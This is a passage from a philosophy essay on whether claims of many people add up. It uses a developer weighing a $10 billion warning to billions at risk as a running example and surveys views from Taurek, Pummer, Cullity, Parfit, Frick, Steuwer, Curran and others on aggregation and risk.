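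His view also has a strange implication about the price of preventing a death. In the one-person case, the developer must pay up to $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, or $10 million per expected death prevented. In the billions case, it could prevent 8 million expected deaths for $10 billion, or $1,250 each. So his view lets the developer refuse to prevent deaths at one eight-thousandth of the price per expected death that it must pay in the one-person case. A follower of Taurek can answer that nobody has a claim to be saved at an average price, and that protecting any one of these people would still cost the developer the whole $10 billion. This is consistent, but it also means that the teacher with thirty essays to mark may go to her concert if she could have gone with only one left to mark.

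### If claims add up

On an additive view, the limit R(*n*) is *n* × K. It reaches $10 billion, the cost of the warning, when a million people are at risk, so the developer must publish if at least that many are in danger. For 8 billion people the limit is $80 trillion, which is about two-thirds of what the world produces in a year and 8,000 times the cost of the warning.

In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), Pummer discusses an argument that supports something like this. You may perhaps save your own life by rolling a boulder out of your way even if it crushes a stranger's hand, but few people would say you may do so if it would crush a great many hands. If the number of people matters when we harm them, it would be odd if it didn't matter when we decide whom to rescue. The argument is more convincing for a developer than for the man with the drug, because the developer's own product threatens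 people. A follower of Taurek could reply that the stranger's right not to be injured forbids crushing even one hand. But then each user presumably has a similar right against the developer, and K should be much higher than $10,000.

It is harder to accept that an additive limit has no ceiling. In Taurek's example, David may keep the drug he needs to survive, although it could save five strangers. An additive view can allow this if David may count his own life as much as, say, ten others, but then he must give up the drug and die if it could save eleven. Many people who would expect him to die for a million strangers would not expect him to die for eleven.

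This objection is much weaker when a company makes the sacrifice. Suppose a start-up worth $50 million has exposed 5,000 people to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. Under the additive formula, it must bankrupt itself if that is the only way to warn them, which would prevent five deaths on average. That doesn't sound outrageous. People who think that a person may refuse to give up his life to save eleven others needn't think that a company may refuse to go bankrupt to save five.

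### Reasons that require and reasons that permit

Pummer has a more flexible account of how personal sacrifice can limit a duty. If you can save a stranger's life without sacrificing anything, you must. If you would lose both legs, you needn't, although saving the stranger would still be better. If you could save the stranger only by crushing the legs of an unwilling third person, you mustn't.

Pummer explains these judgements by distinguishing two kinds of reason. Requiring reasons, such as the reason to save a life, tend to make an act a duty. Permitting reasons don't count in favour of an act, but they tend to make it permissible because they can stop a requiring reason on the other side from creating a duty. Your interest in your legs gives you a permitting reason not to rescue the stranger, while the third person's legs give you a requiring reason not to. By the same reasoning, the developer's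 $10 billion loss could make a warning optional but not wrong, whereas the loss of an innocent contractor's career might make it wrong.

For Pummer, the requiring reasons to rescue people are stronger when we can rescue more of them. The developer's permitting reason depends on what it would lose, which is $10 billion in both cases. The developer must therefore be willing to lose more when more people are at risk.

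How much more depends on how quickly the requiring reasons grow. Pummer says that the reasons to save two people together outweigh the reason to save one, but this doesn't fix a rate. If the limit grows with the square root of the number of people, then

R(8 billion) = $10,000 × √8,000,000,000 ≈ $894 million,

which is less than a tenth of what the warning would cost, so the developer may keep quiet. More generally, if the limit is K × *n*^*a*, the developer must publish only if the exponent *a* is at least about 0.61. It is hard to see what could show that 0.7 is the right figure and not 0.5.

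With any exponent below 1, each additional person at risk also raises the limit on the developer's sacrifice by less than the one before. With the square root, the first person obliges the developer to give up as much as $10,000, but one more person added to 8 billion raises the limit by only about six cents. This is awkward for anyone who believes that people count equally. A defender can reply that the last person's claim is as strong as everyone else's and that only the combined effect of the claims on the developer's permission levels off, which is coherent but needs an argument.

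In his review of *The Rules of Rescue*, Muñoz says Pummer is essentially right that permitting reasons work by blocking requirements. But he asks why a loss to oneself should block a requirement rather than simply be one more reason to weigh. He also finds no new argument in the book for adding up people's claims, so it gives readers who side with Taurek no reason to change their minds. In *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, Sinclair (2024) doubts that the distinction between permitting and requiring reasons can play the role Pummer gives it without the controversial theoretical commitments he hoped to avoid.

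### One rescue at a time

A developer can be required to make a very large sacrifice even if nobody's claims are added together. Suppose that warning 8 billion people means sending each of them a separate message, and each message costs $1.25. The first person's claim can require the developer to spend $10,000, so it must certainly spend $1.25 to warn her. The same is true of everyone else, so the developer must spend $10 billion in total, though it spends only $1.25 to meet each claim.

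Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, shows how little this reasoning assumes. Someone may give her own interests much more weight than other people's and still accept that she must help when the sacrifice is trivial and someone else would otherwise suffer a catastrophe. Because very many people are in desperate need, meeting that modest requirement again and again adds up to an extreme sacrifice. Cullity finds the same pattern in duties to respect other people's freedom. A person can hardly object to a small restriction that spares someone else a far greater one, but there are countless such restrictions. Drivers would have to stay at home for people who are hypersensitive to exhaust fumes, and pedestrians would have to keep off the streets for people who hate crowds.

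In a review of Cullity's 2004 book *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, which has the same title as the book, Brand-Ballard describes the choice between two approaches. An iterative approach treats each further life as if it were the first. The alternative adds up what the helper has already given and lets her stop when the total gets too high. Cullity calls this alternative "aggregative", but it aggregates the helper's sacrifices, not other people's claims.

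Cullity sees a problem with keeping a running total, even though it sounds like common sense. To keep one, I "lump together" everyone I could help and ask how much I should do for this collective. But each person needs help, and her need is no smaller because I have already helped others. Taurek similarly objects to people pooling their claims to demand more from a stranger, but Cullity's objection favours the crowd, because it stops the helper from pooling their claims to give less. If the developer stopped once it had spent $10,000, it would have warned 8,000 people and left nearly 8 billion others with equally strong claims. A follower of Taurek therefore has good reason to accept the iterative approach when costs come in small amounts.

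Most of the cost of a real warning, however, doesn't depend on how many people are warned, because the developer loses sales and faces lawsuits as soon as the fault becomes known. Warning the first person costs nearly $10 billion, and warning everyone else costs almost nothing more. The iterative approach therefore fails at the first step, because the developer is allowed to refuse to warn one person at that price. Assigning each person a $1.25 share of the cost doesn't solve the problem. Dividing the cost this way already combines the claims, because each share is that small only if everyone else's claims cover the rest.

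| View | Limit with 8 billion people at risk | One notice costing $10 billion | 8 billion messages at $1.25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims never combine | $10,000 for any one act | May keep quiet | Must send them all, unless past spending counts |
| Claims add up | $80 trillion | Must publish | Must send them all |
| Numbers strengthen requiring reasons | Above $10,000, at an unsettled rate | Depends on the rate | Depends on the rate and on how far past spending counts |
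| One rescue at a time | $10,000 per person | May keep quiet | Must send them all |

On the iterative view, the developer may keep quiet if warning people means spending $10 billion all at once, but must warn them if the same sum is spread over many smaller payments. The people in danger and the total loss are the same in both cases, so it is hard to believe that dividing the payments could matter so much. The additive view gives the same answer in both cases, which is a considerable point in its favour.

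Cullity himself thinks that the iterative approach demands too much. He points out that we ought to save a drowning man partly because of what he would otherwise lose, such as his friendships and the projects he cares about. But we have no duty to help people get what it would be wrong for them to have. For example, we don't have to unjam a gangster's gun. If everyone had to go on giving almost without limit, it would be wrong for the drowning man to spend much of his life on friends and projects. His interest in them would then be no reason to save him, so such a demanding duty to rescue would undermine part of its own justification.

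In Brand-Ballard's reply, you have dropped a bag of diamonds in a river. You stole most of the diamonds but own the rest. Your interest in the ones you own gives me some reason to retrieve the bag, even if the stolen ones give me a stronger reason not to. Likewise, the drowning man's friendships are a reason to save him, even if he ought to spend less time on them. Letting him drown wouldn't make anybody more generous, so nothing outweighs this reason to save him.

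Pummer adds up sacrifices in another way. He argues that our reasons to rescue people do not weaken when we have already rescued many others, but our permission to refuse grows as our sacrifices add up over a lifetime. This avoids Cullity's objection because it totals what one helper has given up, without treating the people in need as a group. But the argument suits a donor better than a developer. A company that has spent billions warning people about nine faults can't reasonably use that expense to excuse hiding a tenth, because it created all ten.

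### Warning only some people when silence is allowed

Suppose one of the more lenient views is correct and the developer may refuse to lose $10 billion. The developer might infer that, if it accepts the loss anyway, it may warn whomever it likes. Parfit attacked this kind of inference in his 1979 letter replying to the legal philosopher Charles Fried.

In Parfit's example, a rescuer can save either one stranger or five others, and both rescues would take a heroic sacrifice. The rescuer saves the one, for no reason. Fried's argument implied that nobody could criticise this choice, because nobody could have criticised the rescuer for saving no one. Parfit asked Fried to imagine that someone could save either Fried's life or Fried's umbrella, with a heroic sacrifice needed for each. That person could decline to do either, but people could certainly criticise a rescuer who made the sacrifice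 and saved the umbrella. Fried also thought it implausible to call someone morally deficient for being less heroic than he might have been. Parfit agreed, but noted that saving the five is no more heroic than saving the one when both demand the same sacrifice.

The umbrella example refutes the principle that Fried relied on, but it doesn't show that I must save the five rather than the one, because a life and an umbrella differ in importance, not number. As Parfit acknowledged, Taurek would see nothing to criticise in saving the one. Pummer sides with Parfit, on the grounds that the sacrifice gives me a permitting reason to do nothing but not to save the smaller group, since I would lose just as much by saving the larger.

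Suppose the developer can either post a notice on a website for its 50 million paying customers or send one through the world's mobile networks to all 8 billion people. Either would cost it $10 billion in lawsuits and lost sales. It would be wrong to choose the narrow notice, even if it would have been permissible to publish nothing, because the developer's only excuse for leaving people in danger was an expense it has now decided to bear. The customers are among the 8 billion, so even a follower of Taurek would rule out the narrow notice when the wide one costs no more. Parfit's own case is more controversial because the one stranger is not among the five.

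The developer might have some reason for its choice. Fried was mainly interested in rescuers who have one, such as someone whose chosen profession saves fewer lives than another would. He thought they need not show that their reason was strong enough to justify the lost lives. Parfit answered that if giving up the profession would be too great a sacrifice, the rescuer can simply say so. A developer could defend a narrow notice by arguing that a wide one would help attackers, but not by saying that it likes its customers better.

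The views diverge again if the wide notice costs slightly more. Suppose the narrow notice would cost $9.9 billion and the wide one $10 billion. The extra $100 million is a little over one cent for each additional person. On the additive view, the developer must obviously pay it. If claims never combine, the developer need not, because no one of those people could require it to bear more than $10,000. It may then lose $9.9 billion to warn its customers and leave everyone else unwarned to save another 1 per cent. This seems to me about as implausible as anything the refusal to add up claims implies about warnings, because the developer can no longer object that the total sacrifice is too great.

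The duty to warn widely or not at all may seem to have a perverse result. If silence is permissible and a narrow warning is wrong, a developer unwilling to warn the public might conclude that it shouldn't warn its customers either, which would leave 50 million more people in danger. Pummer avoids this by making the permission conditional. Someone who isn't going to save everybody may still save some, and a rescuer who wrongly saves too few can still deserve praise. Regulators have a practical reason to agree, because punishing a partial warning more severely than silence would teach companies to keep quiet.

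### May a company favour itself?

The discussion so far treats the developer as a person with $10 billion to lose. A person has some permission to put herself first because, as Cullity says, a morality that we have reason to accept must leave us room for the relationships and activities that make life worth living. Pummer adds that people may decide how their own lives unfold. Someone may become a humanitarian doctor even if she would save more lives, and be better off herself, as a banker who gave her money away. A company has no life of this kind, so any permission it has to favour itself must come from the people who own it, work for it or otherwise depend on it.

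Rulli and Millum draw a similar contrast, though they are thinking mainly of public institutions. An individual's duty to rescue is limited by her own interests, while an institution's duty is limited by fairness to its other members, who also have claims on its resources. A health service that spends a very large sum on saving one patient has less left for everybody else, so at some point it should provide smaller benefits to more people instead. Institutions can also divide a heavy burden among so many people that nobody bears much of it, as taxpayers do when they pay for a fire brigade.

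A company that appeals to fairness in this way is adding up losses, because its $10 billion is the total of what each shareholder, employee and creditor would lose. If it may add up those losses, it needs a reason not to add up the claims of the people it has endangered.

The view still fails if we add up neither the users' risks nor the shareholders' losses. Suppose the company has a million shareholders who would each lose $10,000, and that each of them, like the developer in the original example, must give up as much as $10,000 to warn one endangered person. If we compare one shareholder with one user, the user's claim prevails, so the company must publish. But the comparison is the same when only one user is at risk. The company would then have to lose $10 billion to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk to one person, or $100 billion if it had ten million such shareholders. Hardly anyone believes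 that a company's duty to a single user grows with the number of its shareholders.

Someone who rejects aggregation could avoid this result by treating the company as one person who suffers one enormous loss, but nobody suffers that loss, and Taurek's whole case rested on what losses mean to the people who suffer them. Adding up the losses on both sides solves the problem, because the shareholders' combined loss then outweighs one user's small risk, and the risks to 8 billion people outweigh the shareholders' combined loss. Limited aggregation can support the same conclusion if it treats both kinds of claim as close enough in strength to count against each other. For companies, this is a better argument than any intuition about crowds for letting the required sacrifice rise with the number of people at risk.

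In practice, the losses would be less even. A founder who owns a fifth of the company would lose $2 billion and still be rich, while a future pensioner might lose a few dollars. The employees could suffer most. Suppose the company had to dismiss 20,000 of them. Many people would rather run a one-in-a-thousand risk of death than lose their livelihood, so if we compare people one against one, an employee's claim might outweigh any user's. On that basis, the company could withhold its warning from everyone to save one job. If claims can be added together, 8 million expected deaths far outweigh 20,000 jobs. The company can also protect its staff without staying silent, by cutting dividends, borrowing or selling assets before it dismisses anyone, and by compensating the people it does dismiss.

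Muñoz would base the permission to favour oneself on rights rather than on sacrifice. You may keep your kidney because it is yours, but you may not take somebody else's, even to save your life. This suggests that some of the $10 billion shouldn't count as a sacrifice. Part of it is future sales to people who wouldn't buy the product if they knew about the fault, and a company has no right to money it can earn only by keeping its customers ignorant of a danger. If such sales make up $8 billion of the total, the developer's real sacrifice is $2 billion. That is still 200,000 times what a single user could demand, so the developer's duty would still depend on whether users' claims can be added together.

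## What becomes of the billions' claims when the harm is only a risk?

In the running pair of cases, each user has one chance in a thousand of dying, so each will probably survive even if the developer keeps quiet. Someone who adds up claims can multiply the risk by the number of people to get 8 million expected deaths. Someone who refuses to add them up can't do this, because nobody suffers a thousandth of a death, so they must first decide what a person who only faces a risk can complain about.

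Philosophers give two main answers. On an ex ante view, we look at each person's prospects before anything happens. A user with a one-in-a-thousand risk of death has a claim roughly a thousandth as strong as that of someone who will certainly die. On an ex post view, we look at the harms people would suffer under each possible outcome. If about 8 million users are going to die, each of them has a full-strength claim against losing her life, even though nobody yet knows who she is.

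How the risks are connected also matters. They are independent if one person's death does not make anyone else's more likely, as with a fault that strikes devices at random. They form one shared risk if everyone lives or dies together. The table shows both kinds at two levels of risk.

| Risk to each of 8 billion people | Each person's claim ex ante | Expected deaths | If the risks are independent | If there is one shared risk |
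|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1/100 of a claim against certain death | 80 million | Very nearly 80 million people die | 99 per cent chance that nobody dies, 1 per cent chance that everybody does |
| One in a million | 1/1,000,000 of such a claim | 8,000 | About 8,000 people die | One chance in a million that everybody dies, otherwise nobody does |

### A good bet for every child

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. The first vaccine would save them all but leave each with a limp. The second would give each child 999 chances in 1,000 of perfect health and one chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but it may still be the better bet for every child, and officials can justify it to each of them on that basis. A third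 vaccine would also fail 1,000 children, but officials know which ones, because it doesn't work for children with a certain genotype. They can't tell those children that it was a good bet for them. An ex ante contractualist can therefore allow the second vaccine and reject the third, although about the same number of children would die with either.

This seems right, but the view has well-known difficulties. Suppose a few people are chosen by lottery for horrible medical experiments that will lead to a cure for everyone else. Entering the lottery might improve everybody's prospects. Frick replies with his Decomposition Test, which requires each separate act to be justifiable to each person at the time of that act. Once the victims are known, nobody can justify the experiments to them.

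The ex ante view faces a worse difficulty when nobody can name the victims in advance. Suppose a developer's emergency team can either save one named user from certain death or remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death from each of a million other users. If the risks are independent, about 1,000 of the million will die without help. But each of the million has a claim at most a thousandth as strong as the named user's, so an ex ante view that compares people one at a time favours the named user. Frick doesn't treat contractualism as the whole of morality, so he can say that other considerations override this result. That makes his position easier to accept, but he then has to explain on other grounds why the team should save the thousand.

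*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) describes the same difficulty as a conflict between saving the greater number and saving the people most at risk. John concludes that the ex ante view identifies something important but may not provide a complete ethics of risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) adds that the view can't explain why we owe compensation to people harmed by risks we were allowed to impose.

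### Adding up by another route, or forbidding everything

The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2011), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, thinks contractualists have no good way to handle risk. If they judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand, they reach much the same policies as people who add up harms, because when risks and benefits fall evenly on everybody, the policy with the best total result is also the best bet for each person. If they judge it by how things turn out for each person, they have to forbid nearly everything. Building a bridge will probably kill somebody, and if that person could look ahead, she would reject any principle that allowed bridges. Fried calls this result "moral gridlock", a term she borrows from the economist and philosopher John Broome.

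Contractualists usually try to avoid this problem by treating harms that are certain differently from risks. Scanlon thinks a television station must interrupt its World Cup broadcast to rescue Jones, but may build new transmission towers even if a worker will probably be injured as badly as Jones, as long as it takes adequate precautions. Kamm would let a town's ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian it killed. But she wouldn't let the town make it impossible for a driver to brake for a pedestrian in front of him, even if braking would kill the five patients inside.

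Fried objects that the difference between a certain harm and a risk often depends on how we describe an act. If a vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people get it, we can accurately say either that each of them runs a tiny risk or that the programme will kill about ten people. Also, no harm is completely certain, since even a loaded gun held to someone's head might misfire.

She is right that a developer can't lighten its duty by choosing the gentler description, since "a one-in-a-million risk" and "about 8,000 deaths" can describe the same fault. Her claim that ex ante reasoning leads back to adding up helps less with warnings, because it holds only if the people who benefit from a policy also pay for it. If a warning cost $10 billion and the 8 billion people at risk split the bill, each would pay $1.25 to escape a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, and hardly anyone would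 refuse. But if shareholders pay the whole bill, the warning is against the ex ante interests of any shareholder whose loss is large enough, so the ex ante view no longer gives the same answer as adding up.

### The comet and the leg

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, takes up a series of cases from Otsuka and adds one of his own. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States. The government can stop it in a way that will cost Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, one of his legs. The alternative spares Bob but gives each of forty million Californians a one-in-forty-million risk of death. There are four versions of the alternative:

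- Dust: a cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that is.
- Wheel: a giant roulette wheel in the sky will kill exactly one Californian at random.
- Guns: a separate gun points at each Californian, and each gun has one chance in forty million of firing.
- Gas: there is one chance in forty million that a gas will kill every Californian, and otherwise it will harm nobody.

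In every version, the expected number of deaths is one, so anyone who goes by expected deaths will always sacrifice Bob's leg. An ex ante theorist who considers only people she can identify will always save it, because no identifiable Californian faces more than a trivial risk.

Steuwer agrees with neither. In Dust, somebody in California is already certain to die if the government releases the cloud, and he doesn't see why her claim should be weaker just because nobody knows her name. He would therefore sacrifice Bob's leg. In Wheel, nobody is certain to die until the wheel spins, so each Californian can object only to a tiny risk, and Bob should keep his leg. Steuwer calls the victim in Dust "doomed" and the victim in Wheel "luckless".

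Steuwer supports this with a story about an air base in the Second World War, where only one pilot in four survived his missions. Under another plan, half the pilots would have flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed behind. This would have doubled the survival rate, but the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks the best explanation is that we object to dooming people, even when it saves lives overall. But the story might show only that people hate sending someone to a certain death, which is different from dooming someone whose identity is unknown.

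Steuwer's distinction makes the cause of a fault very important for a developer. If the fault will kill everyone with a particular heart implant, and one person in a thousand has it, 8 million people are already certain to die and each has a full-strength claim. If the fault instead kills one person in a thousand at random, nobody has more than a thousandth of such a claim. Steuwer accepts this kind of consequence for vaccines, where he thinks it matters whether a side effect comes from a genetic predisposition or a random mutation. It's hard to believe that a developer may worry less about 8 million deaths because the fault strikes at random.

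But the ex post view also has problems. In Guns, nobody knows how many people will die. The chance of at least one death is 63 per cent, and the chance of at least two is 26 per cent. Steuwer suggests that ex post theorists should rank the Californians from worst off to best off, then discount the claim at each position by the chance that the person there escapes harm. The worst-off Californian, whoever that turns out to be, then has a claim against death at 63 per cent of its full strength.

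In Gas, this method gives the same answer as the ex ante view. All the Californians share one fate, so the worst-off person has the same one-in-forty-million chance of dying as everyone else. The ex post theorist must either let Bob keep his leg or add up forty million tiny claims, as a utilitarian adds up the viewers' disappointment to outweigh Jones's pain. So she can't both discount claims in this way and treat equal numbers of expected deaths alike.

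Steuwer also shows that, on the ex post view, the answer can depend on who makes the decision. Suppose a chemical would save every Californian from losing a little finger but expose each to an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. The chance that somebody dies is 63 per cent for the whole state, which may be enough to forbid the chemical. It is only about 1 per cent for Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 residents, which may not be enough. Every county could therefore release the chemical when the state could not, although each resident would face the same risk for the same benefit. By the same reasoning, a developer could weaken its duty to warn by letting dozens of small subsidiaries each decide about their own customers.

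### Ten patients and a hundred million citizens

Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that, for many catastrophic risks, people who reject unlimited aggregation get the same answer from both views. She mainly criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the far future can do far more good than helping people now.

In her central example, a philanthropist called Arthur has enough money for only one of two projects. He can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund research on AI security in a country of 100 million people, each of whom has a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. His donation would halve that risk.

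The research would reduce the expected number of deaths in the country from 100 (100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000) to 50, saving 40 more lives in expectation than treating the ten people would. Curran argues that anyone sceptical about aggregation must still treat the ten.

Her ex ante argument compares people one at a time. Each patient can go from certain death to almost certain survival, while each citizen's chance of survival would rise by only one in two million, so any patient has a far stronger claim than any citizen.

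Curran argues that limited aggregation doesn't help the citizens, because their claims aren't close enough in strength to the patients'. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. He must cross, even though there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. If no one may let a child die to avoid such a small risk, then on the usual test, claims to avoid that risk don't count against a claim to be saved from death, however many people have them.

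The ex post argument depends on whether the risks are independent. If they are, about 50 more people will die unless Arthur funds the research. He can tell the ten patients that he let them die to save about 50 others who would have lost just as much, so ex post limited aggregation would favour the research.

But an AI catastrophe of this kind would kill everybody or nobody, so there is no outcome in which only 50 or 100 citizens die. Curran therefore gives each of the 100 million a claim against death and discounts it by 99.99995 per cent, because Arthur's donation changes the chance of the catastrophe by only 0.00005 percentage points. These claims are as weak as they were ex ante. Arthur can no longer say he expects to save anyone by abandoning the ten patients, since probably no citizen would have died anyway. Curran thinks ignoring the patients for such a slim chance fails to take their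 deaths seriously.

She doesn't regard this as a decisive reason to ignore catastrophes. She thinks a plausible moral theory should allow us to work on them, and should also require us to stop a train that is about to kill a man, however many passengers that would delay. She concludes that there may be no theory that consistently does both.

### Is Curran right to discount first?

One objection is that many catastrophes are much more likely than one in a million. Curran replies that the citizens' claims are weak because Arthur can reduce the risk by so little, and that this would be equally true if the starting risk were 50 per cent.

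But suppose the risk is 50 per cent and there are a million donors like Arthur, each of whom can either treat ten patients or reduce the risk by one in two million. If they all follow Curran's reasoning, they save 10 million patients and leave 100 million citizens with a 50 per cent risk of death. If they all fund research, they remove the risk and save 50 million lives in expectation. A 50 per cent risk of death is surely close enough to certain death to be weighed against it. So limited aggregation favours the research if the donors decide together, but the patients if they decide one by one. Steuwer found the same problem with counties, and here it arises even on the ex ante view.

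Another problem is that risks can be partly shared. Suppose the citizens live in towns, and everyone in a town lives or dies together, but each town's fate is independent of the others'. If each town has ten people, the research would almost certainly save somebody. If each has a thousand, the chance that it would save anyone is only about 5 per cent. The expected number of lives saved is 50 in both cases. If Arthur may fund the research in the first case but not in the second, it is hard to say at what town size he loses that permission.

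Curran also considers an objection to the order of her steps. She discounts the citizens' claims and then asks whether they are strong enough to count. If she asked this before discounting them, they would count, because each citizen stands to lose her life, as each patient does. She could then discount the claims and add them up, and together they would outweigh the patients' claims.

She replies with the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers a lot of time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island. Most people would allow the new route. But if we ignore the size of the risk when deciding which claims count, we have to compare the passengers' convenience with a death, and their convenience never counts. We could then never impose even the smallest risk of death for the sake of convenience.

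This is a good argument against always discounting last. A critic could instead say that a claim counts if it is close to the competing claim either in strength or in the kind of harm at stake. The passengers' claims would count because a claim to avoid a tiny risk of death is no stronger than a claim to a much shorter flight, and the citizens' claims would count because they, like the patients, could die.

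Steuwer rejects a similar proposal. If small risks of death can add up because death is such a serious harm, an ex ante theorist can say so too, which leaves less reason to adopt the ex post view. The proposal would also let a tiny risk of death break a tie between two people's lives. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two people, and saving the first means calling an ambulance that puts somebody else at a tiny risk of death. It would be odd if the rescuer had to save the second person for that reason alone. I find this objection less convincing against Curran's critics, because they want to count a hundred million small risks, not one.

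### What if the endangered person might not exist?

Two acts with the same number of expected deaths might also differ in whether anyone is certain to be put at risk. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) asks us to choose between pulling the trigger once on a revolver pointed at a person, with a bullet in one of its six chambers, and destroying a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The chance of killing someone is the same, but Zameska thinks that an ex post contractualist must destroy the box. Contractualism requires us to justify ourselves to actual people, and there is certainly a person in front of the gun. If we fire the gun instead and the box is empty, we have put a real person at risk for nobody's sake.

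The argument seems to lead to the same conclusion when the box might contain a hundred people, although destroying it would then kill nearly 17 people in expectation. Zameska accepts that this is very implausible but attributes it to contractualism's general refusal to add up claims. A simpler reply is that someone who spares the box acts on good evidence that it might contain a person, and people normally justify their choices by the evidence they have.

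In the billions case, the developer knows that the people in danger exist. If a fault affected only one rare combination of equipment, the developer might not know whether anyone owned it. Zameska tentatively suggests multiplying the strength of a claim by the chance that someone exists to make it. If there were one chance in six that somebody owned the equipment, the developer would treat the possible owner's claim as a sixth as strong as a known owner's. More customers could then strengthen the duty by making it more likely that somebody is in danger, but only until the developer was sure that at least one person was.

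### Warnings rarely compete with ten patients

Unlike most people deciding whether to warn, Arthur must let ten people die to help the citizens, and he can reduce each citizen's risk by only one in two million. Curran also limits her argument to duties of beneficence, whereas a developer is responsible for a danger it created.

Suppose a warning would remove a 1 per cent risk of death from each of 8 billion people, but would also let attackers shut down a hospital's ventilators and kill ten patients. Each of the 8 billion would gain 20,000 times as much safety as a citizen gains from Arthur's donation. Many people think you needn't run a 1 per cent risk of death to save a stranger's life. If they are right, the 8 billion claims count under limited aggregation, and they outweigh the ten even if the risk is shared. Someone who compares claims only one at a time would still have to protect the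 ten patients, even though withholding the warning would mean 80 million expected deaths.

If the notice instead removes a one-in-a-million risk, each reader gains only twice as much as one of Curran's citizens. If that risk is shared, her reasoning favours helping the ten patients over preventing 8,000 expected deaths. If the risks are independent, ex post limited aggregation favours the notice, because about 8,000 people will die without it.

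A warning about a large danger may do little good. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI system will kill everybody, and nobody can protect herself by reading the warning. It helps only if it leads governments to stop the system, and the chance of that is one in 10,000. The warning therefore reduces each person's risk by 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. So a warning about a very grave shared danger can resemble Arthur's donation more closely than a warning about faulty brakes does.

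Now suppose that there are no patients and the only reason for silence is what the notice would cost the developer. Earlier, one person with a one-in-a-thousand risk of death could require the developer to give up at most $10,000. If this limit is proportional to the risk that the notice removes, it is $10 for a one-in-a-million risk, $100,000 for a 1 per cent risk and $10 million for certain death.

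| View | Limit for 8 billion people at a 1 per cent risk | Limit for 8 billion people at a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, claims never combine | $100,000 | $10 |
| Ex post, claims never combine, independent risks | About $10 million | About $10 million |
| Ex post, claims never combine, one shared risk | $100,000 | $10 |
| Claims add up | $800 trillion | $80 billion |

The second row shows that the number of people can matter even if claims never combine. As more people face independent risks, it becomes more likely that somebody will die, and that person has a stronger claim than someone who merely might. If each of *n* people has a risk *p*, the limit is

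R(*n*) = $10 million × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*].

For a one-in-a-million risk, this gives $10 for one person and about $6.3 million for a million people. The figure then levels off just below $10 million, because once somebody is almost certain to die, adding more people can't strengthen the strongest single claim.

When people share a risk, so that either all of them die or none do, the limit on what a developer must spend doesn't rise with their number, because the chance that somebody dies is the same for one person as for 8 billion. A developer would have to spend up to $10 million to warn of a fault that will kill about 8,000 scattered strangers, but only $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone on Earth, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. Few people would think the second danger deserved so much less effort.

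The first row is even harder to accept. Posting a notice might take a few hours of an employee's time and cost $1,000. If claims never combine and we judge them ex ante, the developer is permitted to save that $1,000 by concealing a fault that will kill about 8,000 people. Here the number of people could decide whether there is a duty at all, since no individual's claim is strong enough on its own to require the notice.

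A defender might propose assessing a general rule instead of a single notice. Someone who uses a thousand products, each with a one-in-a-million fault, has a total risk of about one in a thousand, and so a much stronger claim to a rule that requires developers to warn her. But the rule would require a thousand notices, so the $10,000 that her stronger claim justifies spending is still only $10 per notice.

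Limited aggregation does better when the notice is cheap. If a million shareholders split the $1,000 cost, each loses a tenth of a cent. Nobody has to run even a one-in-a-million risk of death to save a stranger a tenth of a cent. Without the ten patients, no opposing claim is strong enough to exclude the 8 billion claims, so they all count and the developer must post the notice.

The case is harder if the notice is expensive. If it costs $10 billion, each of the million shareholders loses $10,000. Perhaps you would have to run a one-in-a-million risk of death to save a stranger that much money, just as you might have to drive across town to stop a thief from emptying her bank account. If so, the users' claims would be too weak to count ex ante, and the company could conceal a risk expected to kill about 8,000 people. Yet if the company had a hundred million shareholders who lost $100 each,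 the users' claims might count. A defender of limited aggregation can stop the duty from depending on the number of shareholders by judging the claims ex post, since nobody's loss of $10,000 can exclude the claim of a person who is going to die. But this works only if the risks are independent.

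## Is there a number at which the duty changes in kind?

Someone who would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five might still be horrified by a coin toss between one person and everyone else. Perhaps numbers begin to matter only when they are very large. Or perhaps a threat to billions endangers something that a threat to one person does not, such as a civilisation or the human species. Either way, the duty to warn billions would differ in kind from the duty to warn one person.

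### One astronaut and ten billion people

Sanders's *Why the Numbers Should Sometimes Count* (1988) tests Taurek's view on an extreme case. You are in a runaway spaceship full of explosives, and it is about to destroy a planet with ten billion inhabitants. You can eject safely whatever happens. Before you leave, you can fire a small rocket that will turn the ship away from the planet, but the ship will then hit a capsule and kill the lone astronaut inside. The inhabitants have chosen to have no dealings with the rest of the universe, so nobody elsewhere depends on them.

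Like many other readers, Sanders takes Taurek to mean that you ought to toss a coin to decide whether to save the astronaut or the planet. This would give the astronaut an even chance of living, but on average almost five billion more people would die than if you simply saved the planet.

Sanders agrees with Taurek that losses to different people do not add up, even when ten billion people die. But he distinguishes the loss *to* a person who dies from the loss *of* that person. People are valuable, and not only to themselves, so the world loses something of value when one dies. Taurek was willing to count valued objects, and Sanders thinks a rescuer may count people in the same way when each has the same amount to lose.

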